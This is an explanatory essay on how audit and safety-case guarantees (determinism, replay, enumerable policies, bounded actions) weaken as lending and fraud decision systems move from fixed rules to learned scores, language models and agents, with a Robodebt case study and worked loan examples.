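# How oversight guarantees weaken as decision systems move from fixed rules to agents

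## Decision systems, the four properties and the safety case

A decision system is software that decides about a person, a payment or a post, or that prepares such a decision for an employee. Banks use them to grant or refuse credit, payment firms to stop fraud, and online platforms to take down content that breaks their rules. Older systems apply rules that people wrote, and an auditor can oversee them by reading the rules, rerunning an old case and looking through the list of possible outcomes. Firms have since added learned models, live data, language models and agents, and each addition has weakened one or more of those checks.

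*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) divides the history of financial automation into three generations. Firms first automated rules, then predictions, and are now automating whole workflows, from gathering information to acting on it. The generations overlap, and a single bank may run systems from all three. Judging whether such a system is safe requires a finer division, into five architectures, because a system can lose its old safeguards well before it becomes an agent.

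### One loan, five architectures

Suppose an applicant asks a lender for a £12,000 loan. She earns £3,000 a month, has missed no payments in the past year, and would pay £1,000 a month on all her debts, including this loan.

A rule engine is a program that applies conditions and outcomes that people wrote. The lender's engine might decline anyone who missed a payment in the past year or whose repayments would exceed 40% of income, refer any remaining loan above £20,000 to an employee, and approve the rest. Her repayments would come to a third of her income, so the engine approves her loan.

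In a hybrid system, a learned model produces a score and written rules turn the score into a decision. In lending, the model is a formula fitted to past loans. It might estimate an applicant's chance of default at 0.08, and a rule might approve everyone below 0.10. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, calls this the most common architecture in working risk systems and gives the example of a payment that scores 0.72 and goes through because review begins at 0.75. If the payment later proves fraudulent, an investigator has to examine both the score and the threshold, which different departments usually own.

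A streaming system decides on each event as it arrives, using values it updates continuously from earlier events. If the lender offers credit at an online checkout, one feature (an input value computed for a model) might be the number of loan applications from the same phone in the last hour. The applicant could then pass at 10:00 and fail at 10:20 with the same form if that number rose in between.

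The lender could also use a language model, a neural network that generates text. The lender would give the model the application and a lending policy written in ordinary prose ("income should be stable and repayments comfortable"), and ask it to answer "approve", "decline" or "refer". Nobody has defined in advance what "comfortable" means in pounds.

An agent is a system in which a language model chooses which steps to take and which tools to call. A tool is any outside function the model can invoke, such as a database search. Given the same application, an agent might fetch the credit file, find a gap in employment, ask the applicant for a payslip, and recalculate before approving. The other four architectures take inputs and produce an outcome, while an agent also produces a path, which the model chooses during the run. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) represents such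 a run as a decision together with a list of steps, from $(t_1, a_1, r_1)$ to $(t_L, a_L, r_L)$, where $t$ is the tool, $a$ is the values passed to it, and $r$ is the result it returned. The number of steps, $L$, can differ between two runs of the same case.

### The four properties

Determinism means that the same recorded input and system version always give the same output. In *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026) write a deterministic step as $s_{k+1} = f_k(s_k, x_k)$, so the current state and the input together fix the next state. The recorded input has to include everything the output depends on, such as the value of each feature at the second of the decision for the streaming lender, or the time of day for a program that reads the clock.

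Language models usually lack determinism, partly by engineering choice. A model computes probabilities for the next fragment of text, and the surrounding program normally uses them to pick one at random. Operators can set the temperature to zero so that the program always picks the most likely fragment, but the answers still vary. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, traced most of the remaining variation to server load. Computers round when they add, so the order of addition can change the result: $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ comes out as 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ comes out as 0.1. A server processes requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions, so the applicant's result can depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

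The lab wrote replacement routines that gave identical output in all 1,000 test runs. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the first version reduced throughput by about 61.5%, a loss that another team cut to about 34%. That loss may be why deterministic operation was still largely confined to debugging and verification in January 2026, according to *LLM-42* (2026).

Replay means that a firm can run a past decision again from its stored records. The term covers two operations. A recorded replay runs the program again using the stored model and tool responses, while a live rerun makes new calls to the model and sometimes to the tools. *NovaFabric* (2026) makes a similar distinction, because only the use of stored responses makes the result repeatable. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a design that stores each model response under a fingerprint of the full request,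 so that a replay retrieves the old response instead of calling the model again.

*Repair or Resample?* (2026) sets out four conditions for a trustworthy replay. The task, code and configuration must stay fixed. Everything the program does between outside calls must be deterministic. The log must hold every response, external input and scheduling decision that affected the run. The replay must return a stored result only after checking that the request and its place in the sequence match the log. These conditions do not require the live model to be deterministic.

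A policy is enumerable if a person or program can list and check every case and its outcome. The lender's rule engine may face millions of different applications, but it checks only three yes-or-no conditions, so its policy has $2^3 = 8$ cases. These fit on a page, where an analyst can look for gaps and contradictions. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) explains more generally that one test covers a whole class of inputs if an analyst can show from the code that the program treats them all identically. A neural network that reads ten numbers, each with a hundred possible values, has $10^{20}$ possible inputs, and an analyst can't read a short list of classes to test from its weights.

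A bounded action space is a fixed, known set of things the system can do, such as approve, decline or refer. An agent that can write freely to applicants, or run code it wrote itself, does not have one, because nobody can list every possible letter or program. Whether the action space is bounded depends on what the system's access permits, even if the system usually does much less.

### Why one property does not bring the others

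Being unreadable, unpredictable and unlimited are different properties, though people often use "black box" to cover all three. Solozobov treats opacity and non-determinism as independent. Ordinary machine learning models are the standard example, since they are deterministic but opaque. A few variants of the loan system show how the four properties can occur separately.

| Loan system | Deterministic | Replayable | Enumerable policy | Bounded actions |
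|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network with a cut-off; inputs and version stored | yes | yes | no | yes |
| The same network; inputs overwritten every night | yes | no | no | yes |
| Lottery approving one applicant in ten; draw not stored | no | no | yes | yes |
| Agent with free use of email; all responses stored | no | recorded replay only | no | no |
| The same agent on a deterministic model server | yes | yes | no | no |

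Governments make some decisions by lottery. Kroll and colleagues discuss the American diversity visa lottery, which randomly selects the people who may apply to immigrate. Such a system has two outcomes and a one-line policy, but its decisions can still be impossible to check afterwards. An article on the London School of Economics blog explains that a reviewer with the full code can confirm that the program selects at random, but cannot reproduce the selection without the clock readings, disk activity or mouse movements that supplied the randomness.

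The recorded input for the agent in the last row includes the results its tools return. The agent's determinism helps an investigator but does not limit what the agent can send by email.

An enumerable policy still limits what the system can decide, because a complete list of cases and outcomes is also a list of possible decisions. But it does not limit what the software could do in a malfunction. A rule engine that runs under an account with permission to move money can in principle do so even if none of its rules call for it.

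### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965. Aviation, the railways and the military adopted it later. The Ministry of Defence's guidance, *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (ASEMS, 2024), calls for a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" for one application in one environment. For a lender, the main harms are loans that people cannot afford and undeserved refusals.

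The consultancy Adelard developed a common notation for safety cases. In Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, a claim is a statement that is either true or false, an argument explains why the support offered is enough to establish the claim, and evidence is the material that the argument draws on. With a line for context, a small part of the lender's case might read:

- Context: version 14 of the rule engine, deciding on personal loans.
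- Claim: the engine never approves a loan that would take repayments above 40% of the applicant's recorded income.
- Argument: the code tests three conditions and nothing else, so a check of eight cases covers every possible application.
- Evidence: the code review, and the results for all eight cases.

If the lender replaces the rule engine with a neural network, it can keep the claim unchanged and produce an equally long test report, but the argument from the test results to the claim no longer holds. The network does not sort applications into eight cases, so the results no longer show how the system will handle applications that nobody tested.

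Adelard treats the argument line as optional where the link from evidence to claim is obvious to the intended readers. Feakins and colleagues are stricter, and criticise a published safety case for an advanced AI system because it links evidence directly to the claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattack. The stricter approach seems right for decision systems, because the argument is the part that a change of architecture breaks. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that classical safety cases assume the same inputs will produce the same outputs, and that once engineers have validated the design, the case largely stands until the next change.

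### Guarantee, measurement and record

A guarantee is true of every run, a measurement is true of the sampled runs, and a record shows what happened in one run. Kroll and colleagues call a fact about a program an invariant if it holds for every input, and a proven invariant is a guarantee. No amount of testing produces a guarantee, because the program may behave differently on inputs that nobody tried.

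*Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) shows how far a measurement can fall short of a guarantee. The paper tests vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, in a mode meant to give identical results whatever the batch size. In one configuration, the results matched bit for bit in all 784 comparisons when running Llama 3.1 8B, but in only 209 of 784 when running Gemma 3 4B. A team that had tested only Llama might easily have mistaken its perfect score for a guarantee. Qin and colleagues' own program comes with a machine-checked proof that also covers batches they never ran, though the proof still relies on unproven assumptions, including that the compiler is correct.

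Measured consistency also depends on the number of runs. Khatchadourian had agents work through each of a set of synthetic financial cases several times. On one task, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, reached the same decision in all three runs on 84% of cases, but called the same tools in the same order on only 26%. More runs would probably have lowered both figures. If a system gives its usual answer 90% of the time, three runs will all agree 73% of the time, but eight runs only about 43%.

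A trace is the stored record of the steps, inputs and results behind one decision. It can show how an applicant got her loan, but not how the system will decide the next application or, if the system is not deterministic, whether she would get the same result if she applied again. Kroll and colleagues add that logs contain only what programmers chose to log, and that an intruder can rewrite them.

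A system can offer a guarantee even though its model offers none. Mandl and colleagues let a language model's work vary from run to run but fix in advance the check that decides whether a result takes effect. Such a check, called a gate, sits outside the model and allows or refuses a proposed action. If a gate blocks every approval above the 40% limit and no approval can bypass it, the lender can again make its original claim. The runs may still disagree, however. The system might approve the applicant on Monday and refer her on Tuesday, and the gate would allow both results.

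### The six arguments

Safety cases for decision systems draw on six arguments, alone or together. Each leans on particular properties.

| Argument | In the lender's terms | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Competent people have read the policy and accept it | Enumerable policy |
| Exhaustive checking | Every case leads to a permitted outcome | Enumerable policy and determinism |
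| Replay | The lender can reconstruct any past decision | Replay: a full record, or stored inputs plus determinism |
| Limited actions | The system has no means of doing the worst things | Bounded action space |
| Testing | Errors were rare on a large set of trial cases | Determinism, if one run per case is to be enough |
| Human review | An employee catches bad decisions before they do harm | Replay and a bounded action space |

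Inspection can miss serious flaws even in ordinary code. Kroll and colleagues cite Heartbleed, a security flaw that remained for two years in software that anyone was free to read. Testing is still possible without determinism, but passing a case once no longer shows that the system will pass it again, so the lender has to run each case many times and report a rate. Human review also depends on some of the four properties, although it may appear to need none. The reviewer needs to see the information the system had, which requires a good record. The decision also has to wait for approval at a known point, which is hard to arrange when nobody can list what the system might do.

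### Correct and fair decisions

A lender's decision rule could have all four properties and still treat people badly. A rule that declines everyone from one postcode is deterministic, can be replayed exactly, fits on one line and has two possible outcomes. Kroll and colleagues use the term procedural regularity for decisions made under announced rules that the operator applies consistently, and they say explicitly that this does not make the rules good policy. Qin and colleagues give the same caution about their proof, since a model server can keep returning the same wrong answers indefinitely.

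Wrong inputs do similar damage. Solozobov describes a payment that would score 0.85 for fraud risk on correct data but scores 0.62 on stale data, which puts it below the threshold for review. The trace is complete, a replay gives 0.62 again, and nothing in the archive distinguishes the payment from a legitimate one. Claims about correctness therefore need evidence from outside the system, such as whether borrowers repaid. For some decisions that evidence is never available. A lender, for example, does not find out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

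## Proving what a fixed rule set does

A lender can prove what a rule engine will do with every possible application, though the proof takes some work even for a short policy. The lender has to freeze one version of the rules, list the conditions and the values each can take, and check that every combination leads to an outcome (completeness) and that none leads to more than one (consistency). It then has to store the inputs and rule version used for each decision so that an auditor can rerun it.

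### A table of 96 cases

Version 14 of the lender's engine had three yes-or-no conditions and eight cases. Suppose the credit team drafts a version 15 with finer bands and two more conditions:

- missed payment in the past year: no, yes (2 values)
- repayments as a share of income: up to 20%, over 20% to 30%, over 30% to 40%, over 40% (4)
- loan: up to £5,000, over £5,000 to £20,000, over £20,000 (3)
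- customer: new, existing (2)
- income verified from payslips: no, yes (2)

That makes $2 \times 4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 2 = 96$ cases, and each should lead to one of three outcomes. The team writes seven rules.

| Rule | Missed payment | Repayments | Loan | Customer | Income verified | Outcome | Cases matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrears | yes | any | any | any | any | decline | 48 |
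| Affordability | any | over 40% | any | any | any | decline | 24 |
| Large loan | no | up to 40% | over £20,000 | any | any | refer | 12 |
| Verified income | no | up to 40% | up to £20,000 | any | yes | approve | 12 |
| New customer | no | up to 40% | up to £20,000 | new | no | refer | 6 |
| Small loan | no | up to 30% | up to £5,000 | existing | no | approve | 2 |
| Loyalty | no | up to 20% | any | existing | any | approve | 6 |

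A short program can go through all 96 cases and list the outcome of every matching rule. It finds 60 cases that lead only to "decline", 16 only to "refer" and 15 only to "approve". Two cases lead to both "refer" and "approve", and three match no rule, even though the last column adds up to 110.

The three unmatched cases are existing customers with a clean record, unverified income, and a loan or repayments slightly too high for either concession. The team had written a rule for new customers and two concessions for existing ones, but forgot the existing customers who qualify for neither. The applicant who wants £12,000 is among them if she already banks with the lender and has not sent a payslip. Depending on the software, the system might stop with an error, return nothing, or fall back on a default that someone set years ago.

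The rules conflict for existing customers who want more than £20,000 and would repay no more than 20% of their income. The large-loan rule refers them to an employee, while the loyalty rule approves them. A program can find this conflict, but someone at the lender has to decide which rule is right. If the team caps the loyalty rule at £20,000 and refers the three forgotten cases, the table has 60 declines, 21 referrals and 15 approvals.

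The team can use the same list to prove more specific claims. All 24 cases with repayments above 40% end in "decline", which proves the claim in the lender's safety case. The team can also pair each case without verified income with the otherwise identical case that has it. Sending a payslip doesn't worsen the applicant's outcome in any of the 48 pairs.

All of this assumes the 96 cases cover every application. If one band covers repayments under 40% and the next covers repayments over 40%, an applicant at exactly 40% falls in neither. An applicant with no recorded income has no ratio, because the program would have to divide by zero. *Semantics and Analysis of DMN Decision Tables* (Calvanese, Dumas and colleagues, 2016) deals with this by giving each column a "facet", a statement of the values it accepts, and defining completeness only for inputs that satisfy every facet. The lender therefore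 also has to show that its program stops or refers any application with a value that a facet excludes.

### Tables too large to list

Ten conditions with ten values each give ten billion cases, so for larger tables an analyst needs a method that works on the rules themselves. Calvanese and colleagues provide one for DMN, a standard notation for business decisions. Write $T_k(x)$ for "rule $k$ matches input $x$" and $o_k$ for that rule's outcome. A table with $p$ rules is complete if

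$$\forall x:\; T_1(x) \lor T_2(x) \lor \dots \lor T_p(x)$$

and consistent, in the sense used here, if

$$\forall x,\ \forall i \neq j:\; T_i(x) \land T_j(x) \Rightarrow o_i = o_j .$$

The second formula corresponds to the "any" policy in DMN, which lets rules overlap if they give the same outcome. The stricter "unique" policy forbids every overlap. Under the "first" policy, the engine applies the first matching rule in the table. The draft of version 15 would pass a consistency check under "first", but only because somebody typed the large-loan rule above the loyalty rule. A lender that uses this policy should still list the overlaps with different outcomes and have someone approve each one.

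Two rules overlap only if their conditions are compatible in every column. The large-loan and loyalty rules both apply to applicants with no missed payments, repayments up to 20%, a loan over £20,000 and an existing account. The lender may or may not have verified these applicants' income, which gives the two conflicting cases. Gaps are harder to find because an analyst has to consider all the rules together to know that none of them covers a case.

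Calvanese and colleagues treat each rule as a box in a space with one dimension per column. Their program sorts the edges of the boxes along the first column and moves from edge to edge, keeping a list of the boxes it is inside. The list stays the same between neighbouring edges, so for each interval the program takes only the listed rules and repeats the process on the next column. If two or more boxes are still on the list together at the last column, they overlap. A region that no box covers is a gap, and the program reports its boundaries as a missing rule.

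They tried this on tables of about 500 to 1,500 rules derived from 235,629 loans on the LendingClub marketplace. They widened a tenth of the rules to create overlaps and narrowed a tenth to create gaps. On one core of a laptop processor, the search for gaps took 0.16 to 18.3 seconds and the search for overlaps took 0.2 to 30.7 seconds. For one table of 1,492 rules, their program gave the reader 812 sets of overlapping rules to review, while a method that imitated a commercial editor listed 23,115, many of them repeats.

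An analyst can also use a general solver such as Z3 to check whether a table is complete. The solver determines whether any values can make a formula true, so the analyst uses it to search for an acceptable input that matches no rule. If the solver proves that none exists, the table is complete. Calvanese and colleagues object that a general solver returns yes or no and does not by itself list the missing rules or the overlapping pairs. However, solvers can usually supply one example, which the analyst can exclude before running the solver again.

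These methods work because each condition only compares one input with fixed values. No method can do the same for all software. Kroll and colleagues cite Rice's theorem, by which no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. If the lender lets rule authors insert arbitrary code into a condition, it may no longer be able to prove what the policy does, even though the policy still looks like a table.

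### Why the same rules can give different answers

An engine whose table passes every check can still give two answers to the same application if the program reads something that the lender did not record. The clock is easy to miss. Suppose an applicant missed a payment on 10 March 2025 and applies on 9 March 2026. The engine declines her because the missed payment falls within the past year. An auditor who reruns the application two days later gets an approval. The lender therefore has to store the time of the decision with the other inputs.

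Rule order causes a similar problem. Aparício, Barata and colleagues (2020), in *ARMS*, describe payment-fraud systems in which one payment can match rules that accept it, decline it and send it for review. Each rule has a priority, and staff can switch rules on or off at any time. If they switch off a high-priority rule, a lower-priority one may decide the payment instead. The system is still deterministic if the stored version includes the priorities and the switches. Ties in priority are more dangerous, because an engine may apply whichever rule it loaded first, and the loading order can change after a restart. Zhong (2026), in *AI-Assisted Workflow Optimization and Automation in the Compliance Technology Field*, proposes a fixed ranking in which regulatory rejections override risk blocks, which in turn override business approvals.

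Some rules also affect later decisions. In the systems that Aparício and colleagues studied, some rules add a customer, card or email address to a blacklist, and others decline any payment involving a blacklisted one. Fraud analysts can also add entries by hand. The same payment can therefore be accepted in the morning and declined in the afternoon even though the rules have not changed, and a record of only the rule version would not explain the difference.

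To address this, Zhong proposes attaching lists and thresholds to the engine as numbered snapshots, and returning the rule, the evidence and the version number with every decision. Thresholds need this as much as lists do. In one of Zhong's examples, a bank's software automatically lowers a cut-off from 0.88 to 0.84 to bring false alarms back to target, so two identical customers could be treated differently within minutes of each other.

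Outside lookups are the hardest to reproduce because the lender doesn't control them. A credit agency may correct a file the day after a decision. Kroll and colleagues consider capturing the whole environment in which a program ran, but call that unwieldy. For a loan decision, storing the agency's response is usually enough. The lender can then rerun a sample of the previous day's decisions every night and compare the outcomes. A mismatch would point to an input that the lender hadn't stored.

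According to Solozobov, a rule engine that works as designed produces five of the six kinds of evidence an investigator needs. The sixth, evidence of timing and tampering, requires separate logging. The lender could number its log entries and store in each one a fingerprint of the previous entry, which would reveal later deletions or alterations.

### The same rule for everyone

The lender can now show what version 15 does, but an applicant may doubt that the lender used version 15 on her. Kroll and colleagues' idea of procedural regularity, the consistent use of an announced rule, addresses that doubt. They break it down into four things an operator should be able to show:

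- It used the same policy for every decision.
- It fixed and reliably recorded the policy before it knew whom the policy would affect.
- Anyone with the policy and the inputs can reproduce each decision.
- No interested party controlled any random input.

Publishing the rules doesn't let readers check whether the lender followed them, and it may help dishonest applicants adjust their answers. Kroll and colleagues suggest a cryptographic commitment instead. The lender publishes a fingerprint of the rule file before taking any applications, and later gives the file to a regulator, who recomputes the fingerprint. If the lender has changed even one character in the meantime, the fingerprints will not match. A zero-knowledge proof can also show that a decision follows from the committed rules without revealing the rules or the applicant's data.

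Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replies that such technical tools cannot prevent discriminatory outcomes by themselves, because the causes of bias often lie in society and not in the code. For example, if the lender had opened few branches in poorer districts for decades, it would have few existing customers there. The loyalty rule favours existing customers, so it would continue to disadvantage people in those districts even if the lender applied it consistently.

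### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a severe test of this baseline because the government applied an unlawful fixed rule on a huge scale. According to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*, the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019. The New Daily (2023) reported that the government collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 people.

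The scheme looked for welfare recipients who had under-reported their wages. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out the calculation. The Department of Human Services took a person's annual employment income from tax records, spread it evenly over the fortnights of the year, and compared the average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the department asked for an explanation. Anyone who could not disprove the discrepancy received a demand for repayment.

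Someone might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, A$26,000 in all, then lose the job and truthfully report no income for 13 fortnights on benefits. Averaged over 26 fortnights, those earnings come to A$1,000 a fortnight, so the calculation shows A$1,000 of undeclared income in every fortnight on benefits.

Something similar happened to "Ms H", according to *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), a report by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies. She said she had left her employer in November 2010, but the tax record showed her working there for the whole financial year. The department demanded A$5,874.53 and later reduced the debt to zero.

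Averaging also made the rules complete, because it gave every case an outcome, even when the department did not know what the person had earned. Under the earlier manual process, staff wrote to employers for payroll records. Their guidelines allowed averaging only after they had tried every possible way to find the real figures, and warned that the result might be wrong. The new system averaged whenever a person did not reply or left some fortnights blank, and the department stopped asking employers. The department expected to carry out about 783,000 interventions in 2016–17, compared with about 20,000 a year previously. This design would have passed a completeness check, which establishes only that every case has an outcome, not that there are grounds for it. The same could happen at the lender if the team filled its three blank cases with "decline" just to pass the check.

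#### What investigators could see

Because the rules were fixed, Glenn could state exactly when the system averaged income and could trace individual debts from the tax record to the demand. When staff replaced the averages with actual earnings, one debt fell from A$2,203.24 to A$332.21 and another from A$3,777.43 to zero. He concluded that the system could calculate a debt accurately if the person entered the right figures, which meant the problem was the averaging rather than the arithmetic. Repeating an old calculation would still have required the original tax data, since people might have amended their returns. The department re-ran its data match before releasing old cases for that reason.

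But Glenn also wrote that the business rules were comprehensive and accurately captured the requirements of law and policy. That was doubtful, because the Social Security Act tests income fortnight by fortnight and, as he noted himself, annual tax figures lack the detail to do this accurately. Anyone who compared the averaging rule with the Act could have seen the conflict, but he did not find the scheme unlawful. The department resumed the scheme after he reported in April 2017, and ran it until shortly after the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of the averaging did not comply with the law.

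Officials had kept important evidence from Glenn. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a senior official intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation. Legal advice from 2014 had already warned that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious* quotes the later royal commission, a public inquiry, which said Glenn's report gave the scheme "a veneer of legitimacy" and criticised him for leaving out a draft passage on legality. His inspection of how the rules worked was sound, but it came to support a different claim, that the government was entitled to use them.

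The available statistics did little to show how accurate the debts were. The department told Glenn that it had never modelled how many were too high or too low. About 20% of the people it contacted turned out to owe nothing after explaining the discrepancy. Glenn was right to reject the description of this figure as an error rate, but the true rate could have been much higher, because the figure left out wrong debts against people who never replied. In a 2015 pilot, only 40% of recipients contacted the department after the first letter. About 2% appealed, which is weak evidence of accuracy when so many people had not responded at all.

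The rule's uniformity probably made the remedy simpler. Every debt calculated by averaging had the same legal defect, so the government could cancel all of them without deciding hundreds of thousands of individual cases. If thousands of officials had each used their own judgement, investigators would have had to work out which decisions were wrong.

#### Checking the rule against the law

Formal methods could have exposed the defect if someone had written down the department's rule and a lawyer had stated the legal test precisely enough to compare with the code. Under the Act, a person's benefit in a fortnight depends on income in that fortnight, so two people with the same annual income but different working patterns can have different entitlements. Averaging over the year treats them identically. A solver could find such a pair in moments, and one pair is enough to show that the rule does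 not implement the Act.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government open its business rules and algorithms to independent experts. It also recommended that every new policy proposal state whether it needed a change in the law and include any legal advice on that question. A lender can similarly make "version 15 does what we wrote" and "what we wrote is lawful" separate claims in its safety case. The 96 cases support the first claim, but the second needs a legal opinion that names the version and describes what the engine does when information is missing. The lender should ask for a new opinion whenever the version or that behaviour changes.

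## Adding a learned score: credit decisions

Version 15 treats every missed payment alike, whether the applicant paid a day late or stopped paying for six months. A lender that wants finer distinctions can move to a hybrid system, which combines a score learned from past loans with a few written rules. The lender can still prove what the rules do, but how much it can prove about the score depends on whether it comes from a points table or an ensemble of decision trees.

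### From points to trees

A scorecard gives an applicant points for each of several facts and adds them up. In the one below, more points mean more risk, though many lenders reverse the scale.

| Fact | Bands | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | everyone | −300 |
| Missed payment in the past year | no / yes | −40 / +110 |
| Repayments as a share of income | up to 20% / over 20% to 30% / over 30% to 40% | −35 / 0 / +35 |
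| Share of card limits in use | up to 30% / over 30% to 60% / over 60% | −50 / +20 / +55 |
| Age of oldest account | under 4 years / 4 years or more | +40 / −20 |

The applicant who wants £12,000 has missed no payments and would spend a third of her income on repayments. Suppose she also uses 45% of her credit card limits and opened her oldest account three years ago. Her total is $-300 - 40 + 35 + 20 + 40 = -245$. On this scorecard, 100 points equal one unit of log-odds, the natural logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance of default. Her log-odds are therefore −2.45, so her chance of default is about 0.08.

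*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) describes where such points come from. An analyst first calculates each band's weight of evidence, which is the logarithm of its share of defaulters divided by its share of other borrowers. If 30% of defaulters and 15% of other borrowers used over 60% of their card limits, that band's weight is $\ln 2 = 0.69$. A regression then fits a multiplier for each fact to allow for overlap between them. With a multiplier of 0.8, the band earns 0.55, or 55 points.

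Anyone can read this scorecard one line at a time, because heavy credit card use takes the same 55 points off every applicant's score. This is true even when a scorecard has too many combinations of facts to list. Fifteen facts with five bands each give about 30 billion combinations but only 75 lines, and a reviewer can check each line for anything mistaken or unlawful.

The same feature limits the scorecard's accuracy. Sudjianto and Burakov point out that a scorecard gives the use of 85% of a credit limit the same weight of evidence in a spotless fifteen-year file as in a two-year file full of late payments. They simulated a population in which the significance of a short credit history depended on credit card use. Among applicants for whom the age of the file mattered appreciably, its ordinary weight of evidence pointed in the right direction only 28% of the time. They built in that dependence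 deliberately, so the result shows that a scorecard can make such errors but doesn't measure how common they are in practice.

Boosted decision trees can capture such combinations. One tree might first test whether the applicant uses more than half of her card limits. If she doesn't, the tree subtracts 0.10 from her log-odds. If she does, it adds 0.05 when her oldest account is under four years old and 0.30 when it is older. The training software builds the trees one at a time and fits each to the errors the earlier ones left. To score an applicant, the program follows her path through every tree to an end point, called a leaf, and adds up the leaf values.

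An analyst can read any one of these trees in a minute, but inspection fails for the ensemble as a whole. An ensemble of 100 trees, each up to four tests deep, can have up to 1,600 leaves and $16^{100}$, or about $10^{120}$, combinations of leaves. Many of those combinations are contradictory, but far too many remain to list. Card use might appear in sixty trees, each time with a different cut-off and alongside different facts, so a reviewer can't look up its effect in one place.

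### What the written rules still guarantee

The lender does not have to let the trees decide alone. Suppose it ranks each applicant's estimated chance of default against those of last year's applicants, so that a score of 0.72 means a higher risk than 72% of them. It then applies four rules in order:

- If repayments would exceed 40% of income, decline.
- If the score is above 0.90, decline.
- If the score is 0.75 or higher, or the loan is over £20,000, refer to an employee.
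- Otherwise, approve.

The rules depend on two repayment bands, two loan sizes and three score bands, which makes 12 cases. Eight end in "decline", three in "refer" and one in "approve". The single approval case requires repayments of 40% or less, so the lender can still prove the original claim in its safety case, whatever score the trees compute. The lender also needs a rule for applications with no score, because the program that runs the model can fail.

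The lender can no longer list which applicants fall into each score band. Under version 15, it could prove that sending a payslip never hurt an applicant. If verified income becomes an input to the trees, the lender would have to prove this about the trees themselves.

Scoring stays deterministic if the lender pins the model version, since a stored ensemble is a fixed series of comparisons and additions. Solozobov also requires that the model not keep learning while in use and that the steps that prepare its inputs not involve chance. For replay, he would have the lender record the versions of the model and of the code that computes its features, along with any transformation before or after scoring. As with the rule engine, the lender must also store the input values, since they change.

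Rounding remains a small risk. When Sudjianto and Burakov computed one quantity in two ways that should agree exactly, the results differed by up to 0.0000007. A difference that small could change a decision only for an applicant almost exactly on a threshold, but it is a reason to pin the software library versions too and to store the score with the inputs.

### What a lender can prove about trees

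Lenders often want a score to be monotone in some input. For example, more missed payments should never lower the risk score if nothing else changes. When training a model built from decision trees, software can enforce this by rejecting any split that would give a lower value to the side with more missed payments, and by keeping later splits within the limits that earlier ones set. The guarantee comes from how the software builds the model.

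A lender that does not want to trust the training software can check the finished trees with a solver. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) does this for 100 trees that predict whether the ground will shift sideways in an earthquake. The aim was to prove that stronger shaking never lowers the predicted risk. Encoding the whole ensemble meant describing two sites that differed only in shaking, and the solver took 480 seconds. The faster method uses the fact that the score is a sum,

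$$f(x) = \beta_0 + g_1(x) + g_2(x) + \dots + g_{100}(x).$$

If no single tree's value falls as shaking increases, the total can't fall either. The solver checked each tree in under a second, and all 100 passed. The same method would work for missed payments. But it can fail to confirm that a monotone model is monotone, because a rise in one tree may outweigh a fall in another. The analyst then has to go back to the slower check.

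Other claims can't always be proved by checking each tree separately. Suppose the lender wants to prove that no applicant with a clean record and repayments under 10% of income can score above 0.90. It can add up the highest leaf value such an applicant could reach in each tree, and a low enough total proves the claim. If the total is too high, it may come from a combination of leaves that no single applicant could reach, so the solver has to consider the trees together. In the worst case, the time this takes grows exponentially with the number of trees.

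Even a successful proof may cover applicants who could not exist. A card's balance, its limit and the share of the limit in use are linked by arithmetic, so an analyst who varies the balance and holds the other two fixed is reasoning about an impossible record. Sudjianto and Burakov therefore treat all three as one block. A monotone model can also still be badly wrong about how much a missed payment matters.

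### An applicant at 0.72

Suppose the trees give the applicant the same 0.08 chance of default as the scorecard did, which puts her at 0.72 on the lender's scale. Employees review applications that score 0.75 or higher, a default chance of about 0.10, so the system approves her loan without review, and a year later she stops paying.

Her default does not by itself show that anything went wrong. If 0.08 was right, eight in every hundred applicants like her will default. The estimate, the threshold and the rule each need someone who can answer for them.

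| Part | Likely owner | Has to justify | Log entry for this decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Data science team | The estimate of 0.08 | Model and feature-code versions, all input values, the estimate, the ranking table and the score of 0.72 |
| Threshold | Credit risk committee | Starting review at 0.75 | Value, version, start date and who approved it |
| Rule | Credit policy team | Approving below the threshold without review | Rule version, the rules tested and the outcome |

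Solozobov warns that the data scientists and the policy staff may both fail to understand how their parts interact, and that the two parts often write to separate logs with different formats and retention periods. Suppose the data scientists retrain the model and an identical applicant now scores 0.76. Her application would go to review even though nobody had changed the threshold, and every log entry would be correct. Somebody therefore has to be responsible for how the two parts work together. Before each release, that person could rescore last month's applications and count how many outcomes change.

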